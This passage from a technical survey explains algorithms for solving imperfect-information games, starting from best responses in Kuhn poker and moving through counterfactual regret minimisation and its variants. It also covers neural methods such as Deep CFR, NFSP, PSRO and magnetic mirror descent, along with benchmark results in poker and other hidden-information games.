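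A first player who holds the Queen doesn't know whether her opponent has the Jack or the King, so the two positions belong to one information set, the set of all positions that a player cannot tell apart from what she has observed. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets. The first player has two for each card, one at the start and one when she faces a bet after checking. The second player also has two for each card, one after a check and one after a bet.

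A behavioural strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set. It is much shorter than a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to every complete plan of play. Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, meaning that she never forgets what she saw or did, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that produces the same outcome probabilities against any opponent. Without perfect recall, there may not be one. For example, a player who forgets her first choice can't reproduce the mixed strategy "left twice or right twice, with equal probability" by randomising separately at each step. The algorithms below also depend on perfect recall, because it ensures that a player's own earlier actions are the same at every position in an information set.

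### Computing an exact best response

In chess, a program can find the best reply by working backward from the ends of the tree and choosing the best move at each position. With hidden cards, the responder must choose one action for a whole information set, so the program weights each position in the set by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there. The program leaves out the responder's own earlier probabilities because they are equal across the set, so they cannot change which action is best.

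A program can compute a best response to a fixed opponent in one pass over the tree. On the way down, it multiplies the probabilities of the chance events and the opponent's actions. On the way back up, it adds each action's payoffs, weighted by these probabilities, across all the nodes in an information set and keeps the action with the largest total.

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker always bets with the King and checks with the Queen or Jack. If the second player bets after her check, she calls with the Queen and folds the Jack. The table gives the second player's payoffs, with each deal weighted by 1/6.

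| Second player's card and what he saw | Cards she may hold | Check or fold | Bet or call | Larger total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | Queen | −1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 |
| Jack, after a bet | King | −1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 |
| Queen, after a check | Jack | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Queen, after a bet | King | −1/6 | −2/6 | −1/6 |
| King, after a check | Jack or Queen | 2/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| King, after a bet | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

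Her bet reveals that she holds the King, so he folds. Her check rules out the King, so he knows her card unless he holds the King himself. If he does, betting wins him 1 when she has the Jack and folds, and 2 when she has the Queen and calls, while checking wins him only 1 in either case.

The last column adds up to 1/6, which is what the best response earns per hand. The first player's strategy therefore guarantees her only −1/6. The value of Kuhn poker is −1/18 for the first player, so her exploitability is −1/18 − (−1/6) = 1/9.

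To play optimally, she has to make her bets and checks less informative. In one equilibrium she still always bets the King, but she also bets the Jack a third of the time and calls with the Queen only two thirds of the time. By the same calculation, the second player now wins 1/18 on average, and several of his choices are equally good. With the Queen, for instance, he loses the same amount on average whether he calls her bet or folds.

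### From the tree to a linear program

A game tree can be written as a payoff matrix with one row for each of the first player's complete plans and one column for each of the second player's. The number of plans a player has is the product of the numbers of actions at each of their information sets. A Kuhn poker player has two actions at each of six information sets, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 plans, so the matrix has 4,096 entries although the game has only 30 endings. In Leduc Hold'em, each player has 468 information sets with at least two actions each, and therefore more than 10¹⁴⁰ plans.

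Behavioural strategies are short, but they do not lead directly to a linear program, because a player's expected payoff is not linear in her own probabilities. For example, the chance that the first player checks and later calls is a product of two of them. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel solved this in 1994 with the sequence form, an idea that the Soviet mathematician Romanovskii had published in 1962. Its variables are weights, one for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of her probabilities of playing those actions. If she checks with the Queen with probability 0.9 and calls a later bet with probability 0.5, "check" has weight 0.9 and "check, then call" has weight 0.45.

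The weights must satisfy linear equations. The empty sequence has weight 1, and at each information set the weights of the continuations add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. We recover a behavioural strategy by dividing the weight of each continuation by the weight of the sequence it extends.

Let x and y be the two players' sequence weights, and let A contain the payoff of each ending multiplied by its chance probability. The first player's expected payoff is again xᵀAy. If Ex = e collects the equations for x and Fy = f those for y, linear programming duality turns the search for an optimal strategy into

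maximise q₀
subject to Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ 0

The vector q has one entry for each of the opponent's information sets, plus q₀ for the start of the game. The inequalities are the best-response pass written as constraints. An information set's entry cannot exceed the total she receives under any of the opponent's actions there, so the largest possible q₀ is the payoff that x guarantees.

In Kuhn poker each player has 13 sequences, and the linear program has 20 variables. The program grows in proportion to the game tree, but solving it takes much more memory and time than one pass over the tree. For large games, researchers therefore use methods that make many passes.

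### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It runs a separate copy of regret matching at every information set. Each copy needs a payoff for each of its actions, and CFR uses the counterfactual value:

v(I, a) = Σₕ w(h) · u(h, a)

The sum runs over the positions h in information set I. The weight w(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent lead to h, as in the best-response pass, and u(h, a) is the player's expected payoff if she takes action a at h and both players then follow their current strategies. The value is counterfactual because it leaves out her own probability of reaching I, as if she had tried to get there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that this omission lets updates continue at information sets the player currently avoids.

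The value of the information set, v(I), is the average of v(I, a) over actions, weighted by the current strategy σ(I, a). The regret for an action in one round is r(I, a) = v(I, a) − v(I). Suppose both players in Kuhn poker start by choosing every action with probability 1/2. When the first player has checked the Queen and faces a bet, her opponent holds the Jack or the King, each with weight 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. Folding loses 1 against either card, for a counterfactual value of −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, for a value of 0. The average is −1/12, so the regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, and under regret matching she always calls in round 2.

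At the start of the hand, her regret for betting is 1/8 with each of the three cards, so she bets all of them in round 2, and her exploitability falls only from 13/36 to 10/36. Later rounds correct this, because the second player learns which of her bets to call.

Low regret at each information set is useful only if it implies low regret in the whole game. To see that it does, take any fixed strategy σ* and change the player's strategy in round t into σ* one information set at a time, working from the start of the game toward the end. When the change reaches I, she already follows σ* on the way there and still follows her old strategy afterwards. Changing her play at I therefore raises her expected payoff by

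p*(I) · Σₐ σ*(I, a) rₜ(I, a)

where p*(I) is the product of her own probabilities under σ* on the way to I. Perfect recall is needed here, since it makes this product the same for every position in I. After the last information set she follows σ* everywhere, so these increases add up to the full difference between σ* and her strategy in round t. Neither p* nor σ* changes between rounds. Summing over T rounds therefore gives

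total gain from σ* = Σ_I p*(I) Σₐ σ*(I, a) R(I, a) ≤ Σ_I p*(I) · maxₐ R(I, a)

where R(I, a) is the regret accumulated over all the rounds. Her regret in the whole game is the largest gain that any σ* achieves, so it is at most the sum of the positive local regrets.

Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm (2024, *Faster Game Solving via Hyperparameter Schedules*) show that if a player has N information sets with at most k actions each, and her payoffs span a range Δ, her regret after T rounds is at most NΔ√(kT). As in a matrix game, the two players' regrets divided by T add up to the NashConv of their average strategies, which therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T. For Kuhn poker, with N = 6, Δ = 4 and k = 2, the bound on NashConv reaches 0.01 after about 46 million rounds. Real runs need far fewer, and Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm describe 1,000 as a typical stopping point.

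### Averaging over rounds

The strategy in any single round can remain highly exploitable, so CFR outputs the average. Averaging the action probabilities directly would be a mistake. The bound applies to a player who picks one of the T rounds at random and uses that round's strategy for the whole hand. Seeing her at information set I makes it more likely that she picked a round in which she tends to go there. The average strategy must therefore weight each round by her own probability of reaching I:

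σ̄(I, a) = Σₜ pₜ(I) σₜ(I, a) / Σₜ pₜ(I)

In the example, the first player checks the Queen half the time in round 1 and calls a later bet with probability 1/2. In round 2 she would always call, but she never checks, so that round has weight zero. After two rounds her average strategy calls with probability 1/2, whereas a plain average of the two calling probabilities would give 3/4. In the sequence form, CFR averages the sequence weights.

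*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies when the latest strategy can replace this average, so that the average doesn't need to be stored. It also derives exact convergence rates for matrix games.

### Sampling

A full round of CFR visits the whole tree. Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2009, visits only a random part of it and divides each payoff by the probability of sampling it, so the estimated regrets are correct on average. In Kuhn poker, a program could deal one pair of cards per round instead of all six, and multiply the resulting counterfactual values by six. Each round takes much less computation, but the estimates are noisy, so more rounds are needed. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes reducing this noise by subtracting a running estimate of each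 action's value from the sampled payoff and adding back the estimate's known average, which speeds up convergence by orders of magnitude.

### Faster update rules

CFR⁺, a variant of CFR that Oskari Tammelin introduced in 2014, uses regret matching⁺ instead of regret matching, weights round t by t in the average, and updates the players in turn, so the second player responds to the strategy the first has just computed. Its NashConv falls roughly as 1/T in practice, although the proven rate is still 1/√T.

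Updating the players in turn accounts for much of the improvement. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* that it often makes solvers ten to a hundred times faster. A common explanation is that it works like an optimistic update with a perfect prediction of the opponent's next strategy. Li and Huang tested this on a family of two-by-two games by giving the second player the same fresh information in two ways. One version added it permanently to the player's regrets, as alternation does, while the other used it as a prediction for one round and then discarded it. The second version ended with a NashConv 5 to 154 times higher, so having the information early is not enough to explain the speedup. None of the three other standard explanations they tested reproduced the speedup.

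Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's discounted CFR (2019) gradually reduces the weight of early rounds, when both players make large mistakes. After round t, it multiplies positive regrets by tᵅ/(tᵅ + 1) and negative regrets by tᵝ/(tᵝ + 1). With the recommended α = 1.5 and β = 0, it halves negative regrets every round but reduces positive ones by only 3 percent at round 10. A third parameter, γ = 2, discounts early rounds in the average strategy.

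Predictive CFR⁺ (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2021) instead applies optimism at every information set, counting the latest round's regrets a second time before choosing the next strategy. It usually does best outside poker, while discounted CFR does best in poker.

Zhang, McAleer and Sandholm found that both methods still gave early rounds too much influence on the average. They start γ at 30 and gradually lower it to 25. With γ fixed at 30, round s is weighted by (s/t)³⁰ relative to the current round t, so a round halfway through the run counts about a billionth as much as the last one. The output is therefore close to an average of only the latest strategies. After 1,000 rounds, predictive CFR⁺ with this schedule had an exploitability 12.5 orders of magnitude lower than the best earlier method, averaged across ten benchmark games. The figure is so large because exploitability in some small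 games keeps falling exponentially. In Leduc Hold'em and two larger games, discounted CFR with a similar schedule did more than ten times better than the predictive version.

### The solution of heads-up limit hold'em

In heads-up limit Texas Hold'em, two players bet in fixed amounts over four rounds. The game has about 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, or 1.4 × 10¹³ after merging those that differ only in how the suits are labelled. Earlier programs grouped similar hands together and solved the resulting smaller game, but a strategy with low exploitability in the smaller game could still be very exploitable in the real one.

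Michael Bowling and colleagues solved the game without such grouping in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (2015), using CFR⁺. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says plain CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory and calls running it directly physically impossible. Bowling and colleagues needed only about 11 terabytes of disk space. They rounded the stored numbers and compressed them, which works well with CFR⁺ because it sets many regrets to exactly zero. They also left out the average strategy because they had observed that the latest strategy's exploitability approached zero without averaging. The computation ran for 1,579 rounds over 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

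The resulting program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because poker's luck would keep a person from reliably detecting so small a loss, even over a lifetime of play against a perfect opponent (200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years). The strategy isn't an exact equilibrium, but its worst case is known because they computed an exact best response to it over the whole game.

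### Solvers of 2025 and 2026

Recent solvers have better guarantees, but these don't always cover the fastest versions. Zhang and colleagues extend the 1/T rate of IREG-PRM⁺, the rule whose regret vector never gets shorter, from matrix games to CFR in sequential games. Their result requires the game to have an equilibrium in which each player's own actions leave all of that player's information sets reachable. Kuhn poker meets this condition, because in some equilibria the first player checks every card with positive probability. Many games do not, because some decisions arise only after a mistake that no equilibrium strategy makes. *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) proves a similar guarantee, under the same condition, for a version that needs less computation because it reuses the previous round's payoffs as its prediction.

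Alternating predictive CFR⁺ has no general convergence guarantee, even in matrix games. It is nevertheless the equilibrium solver in Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden pieces. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving the latest regrets an extra weight of one half, instead of one, is enough to prove a 1/T convergence rate in matrix games with alternating updates. One half is the only fixed weight that satisfies the condition used in the proof.

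Their proof does not extend to sequential games, but they tested the rule in 15 of them, including three situations from no-limit hold'em. They measured how long each solver took to reach an exploitability of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. At least three solvers succeeded in 33 combinations of game and target.

| Solver, all with alternating updates | Fastest or tied for fastest | Among the three fastest |
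|---|---|---|
| Half-prediction CFR⁺ | 14 | 30 |
| Predictive CFR⁺ with a third of the prediction | 10 | 24 |
| Predictive CFR⁺ | 5 | 21 |
| Discounted predictive CFR⁺ | 3 | 11 |
| Increasing-regret predictive CFR⁺ | 0 | 9 |
| Discounted CFR⁺ | 5 | 8 |

No solver was best in every game. Discounted CFR⁺ was the fastest in the no-limit hold'em situations, although it had the fewest top-three finishes. Half-prediction took more than twice as many rounds as full prediction to reach the two smaller targets in a version of Battleship, but less than 1/300 as many to reach a target of 10⁻⁹ in a pursuit game.

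Using hardware efficiently can matter as much as the update rule. Only the numbers change between rounds, while the tree stays the same, so *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) converts the tree into flat arrays once and multiplies the payoffs by the chance probabilities in advance. It then processes each level of the tree in a single batch, and the graphics processor replays the same recorded sequence of operations every round. On eight games it ran 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier solver for graphics processors. One round of CFR⁺ took 0.4 milliseconds in a no-limit hold'em situation with 83,040 information sets. Its results match those of ordinary CFR⁺, apart from rounding.

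### Solvers discovered by language models

Language models have also designed new update rules. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly edit a program and keeps the promising versions. They started from CFR⁺ and let the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite how the solver accumulates regrets, chooses a strategy and computes the average strategy. They scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 rounds in four small training games.

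The best result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games when compared with seven earlier solvers, including predictive CFR⁺ with the schedule described above. Its code was complicated, so Li and colleagues removed parts one at a time to see which of them helped in games outside the training set. They kept three changes in a simpler solver, WOP-CFR:

- It leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average entirely.
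- It discounts negative regrets with β = −0.1.
- It adds a prediction whose weight shrinks over time, and raises the resulting regrets to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities.

The delayed average mattered most. Without it, VAD-CFR's exploitability in the unseen games was about 100 times higher. In Li and colleagues' formula, the new discount multiplies negative regrets by 0.5 at first, as discounted CFR always does, and by 0.33 after 1,000 rounds, although they describe it as "extreme". WOP-CFR's exploitability was about six times higher than VAD-CFR's in the training games but about 25 percent lower in the unseen games, which suggests that much of the discarded code was fitted to the training games.

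Neither solver has a convergence proof, and both come from a single run of AlphaEvolve. The delay of 500 rounds is half of the 1,000 rounds used for scoring, so it may need adjusting for longer runs. Some of the 18 games have three or four players, where low exploitability does not guarantee any player a minimum payoff. The largest game has fewer than 350,000 information sets, because the scoring required exact best responses.

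### When the table does not fit

All of these solvers store numbers for every action at every information set. Li and Huang's graphics-processor program uses about 570 bytes per position in the tree, so a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold about 140 million positions. No-limit hold'em is far too large for such a table. Grouping similar hands saves memory, but it forces the solver to play every hand in a group the same way. A pair of nines and a pair of tens may look alike after the first three shared cards, even though one more card could complete a straight flush for only one of them.

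Fu and colleagues soften the grouping by treating each hand as a weighted mixture of several groups, so most of what is learned about one hand also applies to similar hands, but their strategies can still differ. With the same memory and number of rounds, this gave lower exploitability in a poker game than three standard grouping methods. Other work replaces the table with a neural network. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for the discounted and predictive variants.

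## Training neural policies towards low exploitability

Flop hold'em is a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. It still has more than a billion information sets, and CFR must store a regret for every action at each of them. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) instead trained a neural network with 98,948 parameters to compute a policy from the cards and the betting so far. All situations share these parameters, so training on one hand also changes how the network plays similar hands, including ones that never came up in training.

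This sharing removes the basis for several guarantees. CFR's regret bound sums the regrets at each information set, which works because an update at one information set doesn't change the strategy at the others. An update to a network can improve play at one information set and worsen it at another. A table can store the average strategy exactly, but averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their action probabilities. NashConv is also generally not a convex function of a network's parameters, so a gradient method can get stuck at a poor policy.

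### Neural fictitious self-play

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), an adaptation of fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average strategy. In NFSP, each player has two networks. One approximates a best response through Q-learning, which estimates the future payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learns to imitate the actions that the first has chosen since training began. This second network represents the player's average strategy and is the method's output.

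The best-response network learns from recent play because the opponent keeps changing. The averaging network learns from a reservoir, a fixed-size memory in which every action added during the run has the same chance of being kept. Each player follows one network for a whole hand, so an information set enters the reservoir as often as past best responses reached it, which weights the average correctly. Players use the best-response network in a tenth of the hands and the averaging network in the rest. Opponents therefore mostly face the average strategy, while the reservoir still receives new best responses.

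In Leduc Hold'em, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, and larger networks did better. Training diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a window of recent actions. They also tested DQN, a standard Q-learning network designed for single-player problems. Its deterministic policy was highly exploitable, and the average of its past policies did not approach equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to DQN learning only from its own latest, nearly deterministic play, which covers few situations.

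For limit hold'em, they reported only match results. NFSP lost between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the three best programs of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition, while a player who always folds loses 750. In these matches, NFSP always took the action that the averaging network rated most likely. During training, playing this way had lost less to one of the three programs than playing the average strategy itself. But it also makes the policy deterministic, which probably increased its worst-case loss.

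### Populations of trained best responses

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Marc Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a neural version of double oracle. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random. The program estimates a payoff matrix by playing every policy of one player against every policy of the other, and computes a mixed strategy over each player's policies. It then trains a new policy for each player against the opponent's mixture and adds it to that player's policies. Because the opponent's mixture is fixed during training, the game becomes a single-player problem, and any reinforcement learning method can train the new policy.

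At the start of each game, a PSRO player draws one policy from the population with the computed probabilities and follows it to the end. This avoids the error introduced by compressing the average into one network, but the player has to keep every policy. Each new policy also requires a full training run, and double oracle may need to add very many.

Double oracle's stopping test also becomes unreliable, since a new policy may fail to improve on the current mixture just because it wasn't trained for long enough.

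### Deep CFR

Brown and colleagues' Deep CFR trains a network to predict regrets. In each round, it explores random parts of the game tree for one player at a time, with 10,000 traversals in the main experiments. It tries every action at that player's information sets but samples one action for the opponent and for chance. It records how much better or worse each action did than the current policy and stores these differences in a reservoir of up to 40 million entries. It then trains a network from scratch to predict their average at each information set.

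This average can replace the cumulative regret because the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every action at an information set. Regret matching uses the proportions between regrets, so the factor cancels. Xu and colleagues point out that trying every action from the same position requires a perfect simulator of the game.

A second network learns the average strategy. Its training data come from the opponent's traversals, which sample the player's actions from her current policy. Her information sets therefore appear in proportion to her own probability of reaching them, which is the weighting needed for the average.

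Brown and colleagues prove a regret bound with two terms. The first is similar to CFR's, and its contribution per round vanishes over time. Because the second does not vanish, the average regret after many rounds can remain as high as a constant times the number of information sets times the square root of the network's excess prediction error. With a billion information sets, that error would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁸ for the bound to be useful. The theorem shows that better predictions improve the guarantee, but it cannot certify a policy in a game of this size.

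The experiments are consistent with the theorem's distinction between sampling noise and prediction error. Deep CFR converged more slowly with fewer traversals per round, but it reached the same exploitability. Its final exploitability was higher when the network was trained for fewer steps. Updating one network throughout, instead of training a new one each round, raised the final exploitability by about 50 percent.

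In flop hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, summed over both players, compared with 47 for NFSP. A tabular policy that groups the game's decisions into 3.6 million clusters is about as exploitable as Deep CFR. Deep CFR's average per player, half of 37, is still almost twenty times the exploitability of Cepheus, the tabular solution of the much larger game of limit hold'em. In limit hold'em, Brown and colleagues measured only match results. Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game and lost by 11 to a tabular policy with 330 million clusters.

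*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes the averaging network from Deep CFR. The program keeps the regret network from every training round, draws one at the start of a game and plays the strategy it implies until the end. This method had lower exploitability than Deep CFR in poker and beat it in direct matches, but it requires storing many networks.

### Exploitability descent

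*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot et al., 2019) avoids averaging. In each round, its algorithm computes an exact best response to the current policy and then changes the policy slightly to earn more against that response.

In the running example from the matrix-game section, the first player's guarantee is the smaller of 3p − 1 and 1 − 2p. At p = 0.5 the opponent's best response is column 2, so she gains by lowering p. With a step size of 0.01, she reaches the equilibrium at p = 0.4 after five steps and then stays within 0.03 of it. Ordinary gradient play would circle the equilibrium because the opponent would still be adjusting to her earlier policies.

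The guarantee follows from regret. Let bₜ be the best response to her strategy xₜ in round t, so that she earns v − expl(xₜ). The average of the responses is itself a strategy for the opponent, and no strategy can hold her best reply below v. Her best fixed strategy would therefore have earned at least Tv over T rounds. If her regret is R, then

Σₜ expl(xₜ) ≤ R

At least one of her strategies has exploitability of at most R/T. She can tell which one, because the algorithm has already computed the best response to each.

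For sequential games, Lockhart and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for tabular policies that use counterfactual values. With a neural network, exploitability descent is only guaranteed to approach a local optimum, but it reached an exploitability of 0.08 in Leduc after 100,000 training rounds. NFSP took about a million to reach that level. In two of the four test games, the network also did better than every tabular method after the same number of rounds, possibly because it could generalise across similar situations. The comparison with NFSP is uneven because exploitability descent evaluates the policy at every information set and uses an exact best response, which also limits this version to small games.

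### Regularised policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust a network's parameters to make actions with above-average payoffs more likely. Two policies trained this way against each other tend to cycle, as gradient play does in a matrix game. Two methods prevent this by penalising a policy's distance from a reference policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.

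Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2023. If qₜ(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy, the update is

πₜ₊₁ = argmax_π { Σₐ π(a) qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) }

The first term favours actions with high payoffs. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference ρ, called the magnet, and the third keeps each step small. For a table, the solution is

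πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [ πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η qₜ(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0 this is Hedge, whose latest strategies move towards the boundary. With α > 0, the exponent 1/(1 + αη) is below 1, so the influence of old payoffs fades.

The latest policy converges because the players' effects on each other's distance from equilibrium cancel. Let x* and y* be the equilibrium of the penalised matrix game. The opponent's deviation from y* changes the first player's distance from x* by an amount proportional to (x − x*)ᵀA(y − y*). The first player's deviation changes the opponent's distance from y* by the same amount with the opposite sign. Their total distance therefore depends on the penalty, which always pulls both players towards the equilibrium. If the steps are small enough, that distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη per round. This argument assumes exact payoffs and a tabular policy, but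 a trained network follows the update only approximately.

As with the squared penalty in the matrix-game section, this limit is not an equilibrium of the original game. In the running example with a uniform magnet and α = 1, the limit is p ≈ 0.489 and q ≈ 0.391, with a NashConv of 0.195.

As *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes it, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), by Julien Perolat and colleagues, subtracts a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy from the payoffs, solves the resulting game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. In the example with α = 1, the first two resets lower NashConv from 0.195 to 0.155 and then 0.099. Near the equilibrium, each reset reduces the distance to it by about 36 percent. The exact version of R-NaD therefore converges to an equilibrium of the original game, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed α does not.

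### Do the specialised methods help?

A uniform magnet has the same effect as an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness that ordinary policy gradient methods already use. The most common of these methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits the size of each update. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had looked weak in earlier comparisons only because researchers had tuned it badly. Sokota, who led the work on magnetic mirror descent, is a co-author.

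Earlier papers mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, or reported match results in larger ones. Rudolph and colleagues wrote fast programs that compute exact exploitability in five games with millions of information sets.

| Game | Positions | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
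| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

In Liar's Dice, players see only their own dice and bid on how many dice in total show a given face. In the board games, players cannot see their opponent's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, and exploitability is half of NashConv, so exploitability is at most 1.

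Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. NFSP is based on fictitious play, PSRO on double oracle, and ESCHER, a 2023 relative of Deep CFR, on CFR. DREAM, an earlier relative, had removed the need for a perfect simulator, but its training data is very noisy because it divides payoffs by the probability of sampling a whole line of play. ESCHER avoids this by exploring uniformly at random, so it may rarely visit the situations that matter. The other four algorithms were R-NaD, magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a PPO variant called phasic policy gradient.

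For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 hyperparameter settings with three random seeds each. They created the settings by multiplying default values by random powers of two, usually between 1/8 and 8. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds each, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not bias the result. The 5,250 tuning runs and 1,750 evaluation runs lasted 10 million game steps each and took over 345,000 processor hours in total.

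None of the specialised methods outperformed the three generic policy gradient methods (magnetic mirror descent, PPO and a PPO variant), which performed about equally well. ESCHER did poorly in every game. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to the generic methods but usually did worse. In Abrupt Dark Hex, at least half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, and only about a tenth reached 0.75 or less. PSRO sometimes found an exact equilibrium in ordinary Dark Hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single good best response is enough. The ranking was similar in direct matches.

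The results support the suspicion about tuning. Policy gradient methods did best on average with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven standard software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. But the tuning also gave these methods an advantage in the comparison. Their search started from 0.05, a value from earlier work by Sokota and colleagues that used two of the same five games, while NFSP's search started mostly from settings for Leduc. Rudolph and colleagues asked readers to scrutinise their tuning for this reason, and published all the settings and results.

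They also acknowledge that four of the games are similar and that the study tested only one version of each specialised family, although dozens of PSRO variants exist. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps, so more training could change the ranking. However, PSRO did worse when each of its policies got up to twenty times as many training games within the same total.

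Fictitious play is slow in these games even without neural networks. After 512 rounds with a table and exact best responses, its exploitability was still 0.19 in Abrupt Dark Hex, while discounted CFR had reached 0.001. In a check of their code, Rudolph and colleagues trained an adversary against a neural policy trained with magnetic mirror descent in the same game. The adversary won about 0.20 per game, so the policy's exploitability was at least about 200 times that of discounted CFR. Discounted CFR had the advantage of going through the whole game every round, which is impossible in the much larger games that require neural networks.

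### Learning a model of the game

Training by self-play requires millions of games, so it takes a long time when the simulator is slow. In NashDreamer, Holeček and Lisý train a network to predict how the game continues, and then train the policies partly on games that this model generates. The method works with any policy gradient algorithm, and they tested it with R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent.

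During training, the model receives both players' actions and observations, while each policy receives only its own player's information. Without the opponent's actions, a model cannot distinguish the rules of the game from the opponent's strategy. Holeček and Lisý tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double whenever either player plays Paper. A model trained on both players' actions learned the payoffs perfectly, while the error of a model trained on only one player's actions grew during training.

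In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, R-NaD with the learned model matched the exact NashConv of ordinary R-NaD with about a quarter as many real game steps. But in Leduc, the default version did worse than ordinary R-NaD because the model failed to distinguish the possible deals. The model's training objective penalises internal states that are hard to predict from what came before. A random deal is unpredictable, so a model that merges different deals can score better than a correct one. Retuning the objective helped, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

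Two other games were too large for exact best responses, so Holeček and Lisý trained adversaries against the finished policies. The table gives the resulting lower bounds on NashConv after 30,000 training batches.

| Training method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with a learned model | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
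| R-NaD with a learned model | 0.168 | 1.169 |

The model improved only the stronger algorithm in each game. R-NaD also did much better than magnetic mirror descent in Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids, so Rudolph and colleagues' ranking does not hold in every game. But Holeček and Lisý used one fixed setting for magnetic mirror descent, and more tuning might narrow the gap.

### Simultaneous moves with full observation

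In many video games, both players see the whole state and hide only the move they are about to make. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* introduces Nash-DQN for such games. Its network estimates a payoff for every pair of actions in a state, which gives a payoff matrix. The program solves this matrix game exactly, draws both players' actions from the equilibrium, and trains the network to predict the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state's matrix game. This avoids averaging over past policies but requires solving a matrix game at every step. The experiments trained a DQN adversary against each finished policy in six two-player games, five of them from Atari. In Pong, the adversary beat NFSP by 3.59 points a game but lost to Nash-DQN by 1.72. In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced a policy that hid in a corner, which the adversary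 soon learned to exploit. The adversary lost to Nash-DQN by 75 points. These games are symmetric and have a value of 0, so a best response cannot lose on average. The adversary was therefore far from a best response, and Nash-DQN's real exploitability in Boxing remains unknown.

### Wins against people

The best-known results in very large games are wins against opponents, without an exact measure of exploitability. In 2022, DeepNash, trained by Perolat and colleagues with R-NaD, reached the level of top human players in Stratego, a board game where players cannot see what the opponent's pieces are. Ataraxos later reached superhuman play in the same game using magnetic mirror descent.

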